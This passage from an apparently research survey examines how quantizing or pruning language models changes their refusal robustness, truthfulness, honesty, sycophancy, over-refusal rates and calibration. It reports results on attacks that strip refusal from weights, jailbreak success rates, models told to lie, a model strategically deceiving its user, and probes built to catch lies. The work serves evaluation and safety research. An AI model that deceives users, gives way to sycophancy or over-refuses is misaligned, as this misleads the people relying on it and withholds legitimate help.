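Developers could also try to make refusal less fragile before anyone compresses the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse. During training, they gradually disabled parts that refusal had relied on, then restored them at the end. They wanted other parts of the network to support refusal as well.

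After this training, deliberate attempts to remove refusal from the weights worked much less well. On a 0-to-1 scale of how usefully the models helped with harmful requests, their scores under attack fell from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33. The success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts, averaged over ten kinds, fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. The extra training alone explains only part of the improvement. In Gemma-2-2B, the full method lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.23, while the same training without disabling anything lowered it only to 0.52.

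Over-refusal stayed at or below 4% on 100 safe XSTest prompts, but this result is less impressive because the training data included the test's other 150 safe prompts.

These experiments concern deliberate attacks, and it is not yet known whether the training also helps refusal survive ordinary compression. Spreading refusal over more weights should make a compressed model less likely to lose it by chance. This might help less against 2:4 pruning, which removes half the weights throughout the model.

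### Truthfulness, over-refusal and calibration

Few studies have measured these behaviours in pruned models. When Hasan and colleagues pruned Llama-2, its TruthfulQA score was 45.8% at 20% sparsity and 45.0% at 30%, compared with 45.6% before pruning, so light pruning made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues combined TruthfulQA with a test of robustness to misleading text, on a scale where the original model scores 100. Quantized models scored above 95, and models with 50% unstructured pruning scored below 90. Pruning with LLM-Pruner, which removes whole structures, gave a score of 94, although it damaged general ability the most. The combined score doesn't isolate the change in truthfulness.

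Heavy pruning may damage stored facts more than the ability to use facts in the prompt, so a pruned model could give more false answers without becoming less honest. Jaiswal et al. (2024) found in *Compressing LLMs* that models pruned to 50% sparsity or more remained good at retrieving and summarising information from text they were given. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models pruned to 50% unstructured sparsity with Wanda kept 83% of their original score on knowledge and 90% on inference.

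The 2025 study *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* found that the effects of pruning, quantization and distillation on social bias differed strongly between Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

Direct tests of over-refusal are just as scarce. Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of XSTest's safe prompts when it ran fewer experts, down from 24.0%, and it became more compliant with both harmless and harmful requests. Patel and colleagues' error rates for Llama-2 suggest that probe pruning made the model less compliant with harmless requests, but this is only an inference. None of these studies set out to measure whether a pruned model's confidence still matches its accuracy.

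## Tests of truthfulness and honesty

A compressed model can give a false answer because it has lost knowledge or because it is being dishonest. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internals or vary its instructions to tell the two causes apart. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods.

### True and false statements

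The tests used ready-made Hugging Face builds of eight chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 4-bit builds used GPTQ and AWQ. The 2-bit builds used AQLM, which stores eight weights at a time as a 16-bit reference to learned tables of values. Some builds use one large table, and others add entries from two small ones. Most of the 2-bit builds also had PV tuning, a form of further training.

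In the first test, the model judges whether statements are true or false. The statements cover six topics, including cities, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary, and come in four forms: plain, negated, two claims joined by "and", and two claims joined by "or". In the second test, the model judges 4,450 common-sense claims, some of them ambiguous, in the same way. The table gives accuracy for three of the models.

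| Model | Build | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% | 77.0% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% | 76.0% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| | 2-bit, one table | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| | 2-bit, two tables | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
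| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% | 78.5% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% | 70.4% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 55.4% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16-bit | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.2% | 79.3% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| | 2-bit, one table | 97.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 84.0% | 75.4% |

Most 4-bit builds scored within a few points of the original model. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B was an exception. It still judged 94.1% of plain statements correctly but lost 18 points when two of them were joined by "and", so it had retained the facts but become worse at combining them. The GPTQ build of the same model lost no accuracy on the joined statements.

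The worst 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B got 68.5% of plain statements right and 81.1% of "and" statements right. A model with 68.5% accuracy on single facts and independent errors would get at most about 70% of the "and" statements right. Unless the two sets weight the topics very differently, the build kept more facts than its score on plain statements implies, and part of its loss of accuracy comes from how it handles the question.

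### Popular falsehoods

The third test is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. In its multiple-choice form, the model should give the highest probability to the best answer. In its open form, the model writes a reply, and GPT-4o judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. The same group ran this test on pruned models in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), where they used Wanda to remove half the weights of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

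| Build of Llama-3.1-8B | Best answer chosen | True replies | Informative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2-bit, one table | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| 2-bit, two tables | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 29.2% | 55.1% | 23.7% |

With 817 questions, each share of true replies has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so none of the 4-bit changes in that column is strong evidence of a real effect. Changes of 2 points in the multiple-choice column are also small enough to depend on the scoring rule, a problem Abbas and colleagues documented. The 2-bit and pruned builds lost 7 to 9 points on multiple choice, which is harder to dismiss.

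Fu and colleagues also tested DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, and concluded that it mitigates the damage from quantization. DoLa raised the share of true replies by 3.9 percentage points in the original Llama-3.1-8B but by only 1.2 in the AWQ-quantized version, so the gap between the two grew. It may still be worth using, but it doesn't reverse the effect of quantization.

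*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broader audit, suggests that truthfulness mostly declines along with general ability. It scored compressed copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B relative to the original models, which were set at 100. The truthfulness score averages results for misinformation from the model's own knowledge, misinformation when the model is given evidence, hallucination and sycophancy. The 4-bit copies scored between 91 and 94. Pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered the score to 56 for Llama and 87 for Qwen. Across 17 combinations of model and method, truthfulness correlated strongly with retained performance, while safety had almost no correlation with it (−0.04).

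Truthfulness doesn't track knowledge exactly. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama kept more than 99% of the original model's score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 91% and 93% of its truthfulness score. A quantized model can evidently still pick a fact from a list but be somewhat worse at sticking to it elsewhere.

### Instructions to lie

Fu and colleagues tested honesty by putting an instruction before the true-or-false questions. The instruction was to be honest, to judge neutrally, or to lie, and each kind had six wordings. The model's answers were stable and mostly accurate under the honest and neutral instructions. Under instructions to lie, accuracy varied widely with the wording, and the model often changed right answers to wrong ones.

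This happened at 16, 4 and 2 bits. The paper's summary describes quantized models as "very susceptible" to misleading prompts, but the original models were too. The experiment doesn't establish that quantization makes a model easier to prompt into lying, and Fu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

It is also doubtful that the test measures the kind of dishonesty that matters for safety. A lie told on request is dishonest by the definition used so far, but it wouldn't deceive the person who requested it, so it is closer to playing a part. A model that misleads someone who expects the truth is more worrying, and a high score for lying on request is weak evidence that a model tends to do this.

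Differences in how well models follow instructions can also distort comparisons between precisions. Suppose a full-precision model judges 95 of 100 statements correctly when told to be honest and 20 when told to lie, while its compressed copy gets 95 and 50. The copy lies less, but perhaps only because it follows instructions less well. Hong and colleagues suspected that kind of damage in their 3-bit GPTQ model. A test of honesty would need a control task with instructions that are equally hard to follow but don't involve lying, such as giving the answers in a code.

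### Whether the model still represents the truth

Fu and colleagues next trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activation at the last token before the answer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising cities or elements.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose through the lower layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones. The accuracy curves were almost identical for the original and the 4-bit AWQ build, and for honest and deceptive instructions. The 4-bit build therefore still contained the information needed to answer correctly when it called a true statement false on request, which rules out lost knowledge as the main explanation for those answers.

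The evidence about what the model believes is weaker. Fu and colleagues count a model as "knowing" the truth if a linear classifier can read it from the model's activations, but a model may carry such information without using it. If the model always lies, a classifier can also find the truth by detecting the planned answer and inverting it. The result is more informative for wordings that produced a mixture of lies and true answers, because the truth can't be inferred from the planned answer alone. The accuracy comparison covers one model and one 4-bit build, so it provides little evidence about the 2-bit builds that did worst.

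Pruning does damage this signal. In the pruning study by Fu and colleagues, removing half the weights lowered the average accuracy of newly trained probes from 90.1% to 77.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-13B and from 92.9% to 84.6% in Mistral-7B. The size of the drop depends on the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe designed to handle negated statements fell from 93.2% to 85.6%, while a probe that learns without truth labels fell from 82.2% to 55.2%, close to guessing.

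The group's own pruning method, which removes fewer weights from the layers that best separate true from false, recovered little of this loss, raising the 77.8% to 80.8%. The pruned model was also much worse at ordinary tasks, with accuracy on one set of yes-or-no reading questions falling from 82.5% to 60.5%. Its false statements are harder to call lies because its internal representations separate true from false less clearly. For the same reason, probes used to catch lies are likely to make more mistakes after heavy pruning.

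A model's behaviour can also change when the signal stays intact. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had picked up a preference for pandas through subliminal learning, in which training text passes on a trait without mentioning it. One 4-bit method raised the probability of choosing pandas from about 55% to 64%, while another, NF4, cut the strength of the preference to about 0.3 times its 16-bit value, even though the two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size. The preference is unrelated to truthfulness, but the result is a reason to test a 4-bit model's outputs as well as its internal representations.

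### Rare words that small models can no longer define

Quantization to about 2.6 bits can remove knowledge from a model without making it less fluent. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to write three sentences using a given word and, separately, to define the word in one sentence. A program checked the definitions against a list of acceptable synonyms. The program was somewhat too strict, but a judge model that graded all 98,409 definitions found losses of about the same size.

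In one case, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge", a mournful song, at full precision. The Q2_K build replied that it was not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". The same build still used the word in every sentence it was asked to write, including "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

| Model | Word included, 16-bit → Q2_K | Definition correct, 16-bit → Q2_K |
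|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

Every model below 2 billion parameters lost at least a fifth of its correct definitions at the lowest precision tested. Most models above 3 billion lost less than 15%, though the Q2_K builds of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were unusable. Q4_K_M caused no significant loss in any model with a billion parameters or more. The loss also depended on who made the build, with Llama-3.2-1B losing 61% of its correct definitions in one provider's Q2_K file and 44% in another's.

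The gap between the two tasks isn't surprising in itself, because copying a supplied word into a sentence is much easier than defining it. Comparing the rare words with 100 common words gives better evidence. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its definitions of rare words and 12% of its definitions of common words, and the 12% loss was not significant. Six of the eight smallest models lost a significantly larger share of rare-word definitions than of common-word definitions.

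The effect of rarity may differ for other kinds of knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression harmed performance more on questions about popular people and places than on questions about obscure ones.

The quantized model invents false definitions, most likely because it has lost knowledge of the words' meanings. The task gives it no reason to mislead, and the same model answers correctly at full precision. However, Singh and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the weights could still encode the meaning of "dirge" even though the question doesn't elicit it. Offering the correct definition among several options, or probing the activations, would help determine whether they do.

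### Tool calls by quantized agents

Models that act as agents complete tasks by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an account. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested six models on simulated customer service at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 456 conversations per setting. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as the phone's airplane mode switch, and the agent can only ask the customer to use them.

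The clearest damage was in Gemma-4-31B. The share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% (649 calls) at full precision to 38.3% (1,646 calls) at 4 bits. All but three of those 1,646 calls named a tool that the original model had also wrongly called. The telecom error rates did not change significantly at 8 bits in any model.

In these calls, which look like fabrication, the agent was confusing its own role with the customer's. Of the 24 names, 23 belonged to real tools on the customer's side, and the last nearly matched one. Showing the agent the list of tools again after each failed call reduced the error rate at 4 bits from 38.3% to 2.9%, so it could still tell the two roles apart. A model that tends to ignore a distinction at full precision ignores it more often after rounding, and neither lying nor lost knowledge describes this failure well.

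The claim that quantization creates almost no new failures needs qualification. The original model's 649 errors already included nearly all of the 24 names, so few new names could appear after quantization. When the researchers compared tasks instead of names, the error rate had risen by about 17 or 18 points, whether the original model had failed at the task often or rarely. Many of the errors after quantization therefore involved names the original model had already used in errors, but occurred on tasks it had done well.

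Gemma-4-31B's final scores at full precision and 4 bits were close, at 66.7% and 65.4% of tasks completed, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. With a limit of two, the gap would have been 16.7 points.

Models that rarely made erroneous calls at full precision mostly still made few after quantization. Qwen-3.6-27B's rate was 0.4% before quantization and 0.5% after. However, a high initial rate did not reliably predict a large increase. The rate for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma-4 rose from 19.3% to 23.1%, which is not a significant change.

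### Sycophancy, lying under pressure and admitting ignorance

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when they object. von Rad and colleagues included 419 prompts on sycophancy in their audit, but their truthfulness score averages sycophancy with three other parts. A score of 91 could mean that all four parts fell by 9%, or that the sycophancy score alone fell by 36%.

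*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of a sycophancy benchmark, includes a small comparison of Qwen3-4B at 4 bits and at full precision. The two versions gave the same first answer on 39 of 40 questions. The comparison tested whether quantization explained an effect of position on how often the model gave in, and the effect was similar in both versions (−7.8 and −11.1 points). These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't show whether the two versions gave in equally often overall.

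Margins may not help predict whether a model gives in to a user who disagrees with it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user proposes a different answer, most models with chat training abandon answers with large margins as often as those with small margins. If so, the questions on which compression is likely to change a model's own answer may differ from those on which the compressed model gives in to a user.

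There is even less evidence on how compression affects lying under pressure. Tests of this behavior give a model a goal that honesty would hinder, without telling it to lie. Scheurer and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained to be honest can strategically deceive its user in that situation. No published study seems to compare a full-precision model with its compressed copies on this kind of task. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports comparable results with 4-bit and 16-bit base models, but its experiments trained adapters on top of those models rather than compressing a finished model.

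Tests of admitting ignorance exist too, and they would need adjusting for compressed models. *BeHonest* (2024) first estimates which questions a model can answer, then calculates

$$\text{self-knowledge rate} = \frac{N_{\text{known, answered correctly}} + N_{\text{unknown, admitted}}}{N}$$

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and its compressed copy can answer only 50 of those 60. If the copy outputs "I don't know" for the ten it can no longer answer, it has lost knowledge but is no less honest, whereas if it makes up answers, it has started to fabricate. A test that reused the list of questions the original could answer would count both responses as failures, so researchers have to make a new list for each version of the model.

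No such comparison seems to have been published for quantized or pruned weights, although there are related measures, such as how often a model chooses "unknown" on BBQ. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) studies a related problem, in which compressing the context removes the evidence for an answer. The model did not reliably abstain in these cases without being trained to.

Quantizing weights to 2 bits may have made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to withhold an answer on TruthfulQA. Fu and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The one-table 2-bit build gave informative replies to 44.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for the original. But "uninformative" covers more than admissions of ignorance. At least 12.4% of the original model's replies must have been both uninformative and false, since 72.5% were uninformative and 39.9% were false. Counting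 the "no comment" replies separately would show whether the 2-bit build gives fewer of them.

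## Tests of calibration and confidence

A compressed model that has lost knowledge does less harm if it stays well calibrated, because users can then check the answers it is unsure of. Most calibration tests use multiple-choice questions and treat the probability the model gives its chosen option as its confidence. In Kadadekar's data, drift in confidence did not identify the builds that had lost refusals, so calibration and refusal need separate tests.

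### What expected calibration error measures

For $n$ answers in $M$ confidence groups, the formula for ECE is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which fall into two groups. On the first 60 its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.80, and on the other 40 its average confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident on the 60 and underconfident on the 40. Without the absolute values, these errors would partly cancel and give 0.04, the gap between average confidence (0.78) and accuracy (0.74) over all 100 answers.

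A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check. If this model gave every answer a confidence of 0.74, which is its accuracy, its ECE would fall to zero, but users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Researchers usually measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.59 in the original example and would be 0.5, the same as chance, if every answer had the same confidence.

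A model can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, "yes" is correct about 62% of the time, so a model that always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.62 has an ECE of zero. If quantization made it always answer "no" with the same confidence, it would be right 38% of the time and its ECE would rise to 0.24, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones before quantization either.

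### Early results with 4-bit GPTQ

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) began research on this question with *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* They used GPTQ to quantize 13 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters to 4 bits: LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, five sizes of BLOOM and six of OPT. They compared accuracy and calibration on six sets of common-sense and reading questions. For most tests with more than two options, they used a variant of ECE that divides predictions into groups of equal size.

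The reported calibration errors generally rose, but most changes were small and some were decreases. The largest increase was for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Its error rose by 4.1 points from 37.8. On BoolQ, the errors of the smallest OPT and BLOOM models fell by 3.5 and 2.9 points.

On HellaSwag, the models were badly overconfident even before quantization. LLaMA-7B had an average confidence of 96.8% in the endings it chose but was right 56.9% of the time. Quantizing it with GPTQ barely changed that confidence but lowered the average probability it assigned to the correct ending from 56.8% to 53.7%. That probability also fell by 1.4 points in Mistral-7B, 1.0 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.6 in OPT-6.7B. All four drops are statistically significant.

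These drops probably reflect lost accuracy more than lost confidence. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the average probability it gives the correct option is close to its accuracy. In the four full-precision models, the two numbers differed by at most 0.25 points. LLaMA-7B more clearly lost confidence on BoolQ, where its average confidence in its chosen answer fell from 75.8% to 69.0%.

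Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence shifted most on questions where the original model was unsure. This fits the earlier finding that answers flip most often when the original model only narrowly preferred them, but some of the pattern comes from how log-odds convert to probabilities. Raising the log-odds of an answer by 0.5 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.994. Rounding could therefore change the log-odds equally on every question and still appear to affect the uncertain answers most.

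Lower confidence can improve calibration if the model was overconfident. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports slightly lower confidence at 4 bits in most cases and larger drops in others, such as 13% and 11% for Llama-2-7B on two datasets. Whether such a drop worsens calibration depends on how much accuracy also fell. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence shifts the most when the tuning sample is generic text from Wikipedia or the web, and Proskurina and colleagues had used web text.

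### Losses that come from favouring one answer

Abbas and colleagues measured ECE in their eight small models on five question sets at 8 and 4 bits, which gave 80 comparisons with full precision. The largest change was a rise of 0.154, in SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ at 4 bits. This is close to the hypothetical case above. The model's probability of "yes" was almost unrelated to the correct answer both before quantization (AUROC 0.517) and after (0.553), but the share of questions it answered "yes" fell from 58% to 19%.

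To remove this shift, they added one constant to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, choosing the constant on one half of the questions and applying it to the other. This changes the balance between "yes" and "no" but not how the model ranks the questions by their probability of "yes". With the shift removed, the change in ECE was −0.031 instead of +0.154. The second-largest increase, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, became a decrease of 0.008. That model separates "yes" from "no" questions on BoolQ better than chance (AUROC 0.77), so the problem isn't limited to models that are guessing.

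The correction explains these losses, but they still affect anyone who uses the models without it. Uncorrected, the 4-bit SmolLM2-135M answers "no" to four questions in five, and its accuracy fell by 10.7 points. This kind of shift is easy to repair with a few labelled examples, but lost discrimination is not.

Of the 80 changes, 11 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Six of the 11 were improvements. The largest improvement, a fall of 0.071 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on BoolQ, was still 0.055 after the same correction, so a change in the preferred answer doesn't fully explain it.

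A change that isn't statistically significant may still be large if the measurement is noisy, so Abbas and colleagues also tested whether each change was reliably smaller than a chosen margin. Of the 80 changes, 48 were reliably smaller than 0.02, and 68 were reliably smaller than 0.03. Both margins are below the rise of about 0.04 that Proskurina and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B. The results are good evidence against a general loss of calibration in these models, though they don't rule out losses of 0.03 or more in a few cases.

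Larger losses occur when quantization damages accuracy. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated round-to-nearest quantization in two small Qwen3 models and tested them on 1,200 questions with lettered options. They presented each question's options in eight orders. The table's last column gives the ECE after averaging the probabilities over four orders that together put every option in every position once.

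| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE, orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.020 |
| | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| | 3 | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.514 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 0.240 | 0.083 |
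| | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.097 |
| | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.086 |
| | 3 | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.351 | 0.060 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is flat down to 6 bits. At 4 bits, accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, so the models become more overconfident. The smaller model also develops a strong preference for particular answer letters. Averaging over different orders of the answer options reduces the rise in ECE from 0.150 to 0.055 in the smaller model and from 0.044 to 0.002 in the larger one. This fits the explanation from Abbas and colleagues, but besides canceling a letter preference, averaging lowers confidence wherever the answers disagree across orders, and it leaves the 4-bit version of the smaller model underconfident.

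The 3-bit rows show why ECE should be read alongside other metrics. After averaging, both 3-bit models have a lower ECE than the 4-bit ones, even though they are guessing. Their ECE is lower because their confidence has dropped close to their accuracy, which is about 25% on four-option questions.

The losses at 4 bits may not be specific to rounding. When Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size, ECE rose to 0.224 in the smaller model and 0.319 in the larger one. The noise did less damage than rounding in one model and more in the other. The study also used the simplest quantizer, so better methods should lose less at 4 bits.

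### Calibration at 8 bits

The largest test of calibration under 8-bit quantization found almost no effect. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained three Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose among listed options and report a probability for each. They compared the 16-bit models with Q8_0 builds on 307,900 decisions. Quantization shrank the files by nearly half and changed ECE by −0.001, +0.017 and −0.040 percentage points. The largest change is 0.0004 on the scale used above.

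Individual answers were less stable. The preferred option changed in 0.8% to 1.1% of decisions, and in 3% or more on questions that ask for a rating. In each model, around 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. The average probability moved by roughly 0.002, but the largest single change was 0.17 to 0.28, depending on the model. Anyone who acts only when the probability exceeds a threshold could therefore see different results in a few cases. The 8-bit builds also ran in different software, and in a smaller check on the 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the software changed as many answers as changing the precision.

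These models were unusually well calibrated before quantization, because Yan and Guo trained them on probabilities and then rescaled their confidence with a single number, called a temperature. The 8-bit builds reused the temperature from the 16-bit models without any apparent harm. An ordinary chat model might respond differently to quantization. A pooled ECE can also hide opposite changes in different fields. Rescaling one of Yan and Guo's other models lowered its overall ECE from 0.97% to 0.14% but raised it on medical questions from 0.16% to 0.90%.

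### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Quantization can weaken discrimination as well as calibration. In the Qwen3 tests by Khan and colleagues, going from 16 to 4 bits lowered AUROC from 0.69 to 0.56 in the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.75 in the larger one. At 4 bits, the smaller model's confidence was close to useless for deciding which answers to trust. How often the model gave the same answer in different orders was a better guide (AUROC 0.65), but measuring this takes four runs per question.

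Milder quantization has a smaller effect. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in the Q5_K_M format.

| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, Q5_K_M |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 |

The subjects rank in the same order in both versions. With only four subjects, that would happen by chance one time in 24, and the model sampled its answers at random, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little. Cacioli also used a measure similar to AUROC that adjusts for each subject's difficulty. By that measure, arts fell from first place to last. Cacioli attributes the reversal to the adjustment, which divides by a small and unstable number, and recommends AUROC for comparing precisions.

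People who use confidence to decide when a model should abstain can set the threshold on the quantized model itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, with a 10% limit on the error rate. The error rate stayed below the limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits, even though 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points. The models, especially Gemma, answered a smaller share of the questions instead. The result doesn't show that a threshold chosen at full precision would keep the error rate below the limit at 4 bits.

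### Confidence stated in words

All of these tests measure confidence from the model's probabilities. Users of a chat model rarely see those, and may instead ask the model how sure it is. The confidence it states can differ from the probabilities, because the statement is text that the model generates. No published study seems to have measured how quantization affects stated confidence in a text-only model.

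The closest evidence comes from Qwen2-VL, a model that also accepts images. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked versions of the model to identify the food in 100 photographs from four options and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. Each photograph appeared in a clean version and 18 degraded ones, for example blurred or too dark.

| Measure | 2B, 16 bits | 2B, 4 bits | 7B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
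| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies that state a confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Stated confidence was of little use at either precision. In the 16-bit model it had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for token probabilities, because it stayed near 90% and the model was right about 90% of the time. But it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

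The clearest effect of quantization was that a third of the replies no longer included a confidence. The slight rise in AUROC for stated confidence may therefore come from comparing different sets of replies. The change in format could also explain part of the apparently serious fall in AUROC for token probabilities, from 0.95 to 0.80. When a reply begins with the name of the food instead of "Answer:", the probability of its first token also reflects how likely the model was to skip the requested format. Ferdous did not test the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so its good results don't show that larger models are unaffected by quantization.

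### Calibration after pruning

Calibration in pruned models has received even less attention. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) studied the removal of whole attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for models pruned weight by weight, as with Wanda or SparseGPT.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models that have 32 or 36, starting with the layers that changed their input the least. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise as more layers were removed, and on some tasks it fluctuated much more than accuracy did. In the Qwen3 models, ECE improved on sentiment classification tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy fell together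 on these tests, which narrows the gap between them without making the model better.

A preference for one answer may distort some of these results too. On one test of film reviews, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 49.1% with either one or 16 layers removed. A model would score about the same by giving every review the same label, and if it did, its ECE would depend mostly on its confidence in that label. Tropeano and colleagues did not separate this effect from a loss of calibration.

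### Withholding judgement

A model can also express uncertainty by choosing "unknown" when a question has no clear answer, and models do this less often at low precision. This behavior matters for reasons similar to those for calibration, but it isn't calibration in the strict sense, because a model can choose "unknown" with too much or too little confidence.

Rath and Maliakkal tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. Each model answered every question five times. On average, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits, and it fell at every step in all three models. Of the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at full precision, less than 1% drew at least one at 8 bits, 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits, and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits.

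Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens the restraint a model learned in later training, so that it falls back on stereotypes. Their averages also fit a simpler explanation. If 31% of the answers had turned into random guesses among the three options, the results would look much the same:

| Answer | Full precision | 3 bits | With 31% random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
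| Stereotyped | 17.5% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Other group | 6.1% | 12.7% | 14.5% |

Stereotyped answers are only about 2 points more common than guessing would produce. But guessing can't explain Mistral-7B's result, because its share of stereotyped answers rose above one third. Mistral is also the best evidence for a loss of restraint without general damage, since its perplexity increased by only 10%, compared with 83% for Phi-3.5-mini. All these shares exclude replies that the software couldn't read as an answer. Rath and Maliakkal don't report how many replies were excluded at each precision, and a badly damaged model may well produce more unreadable replies.

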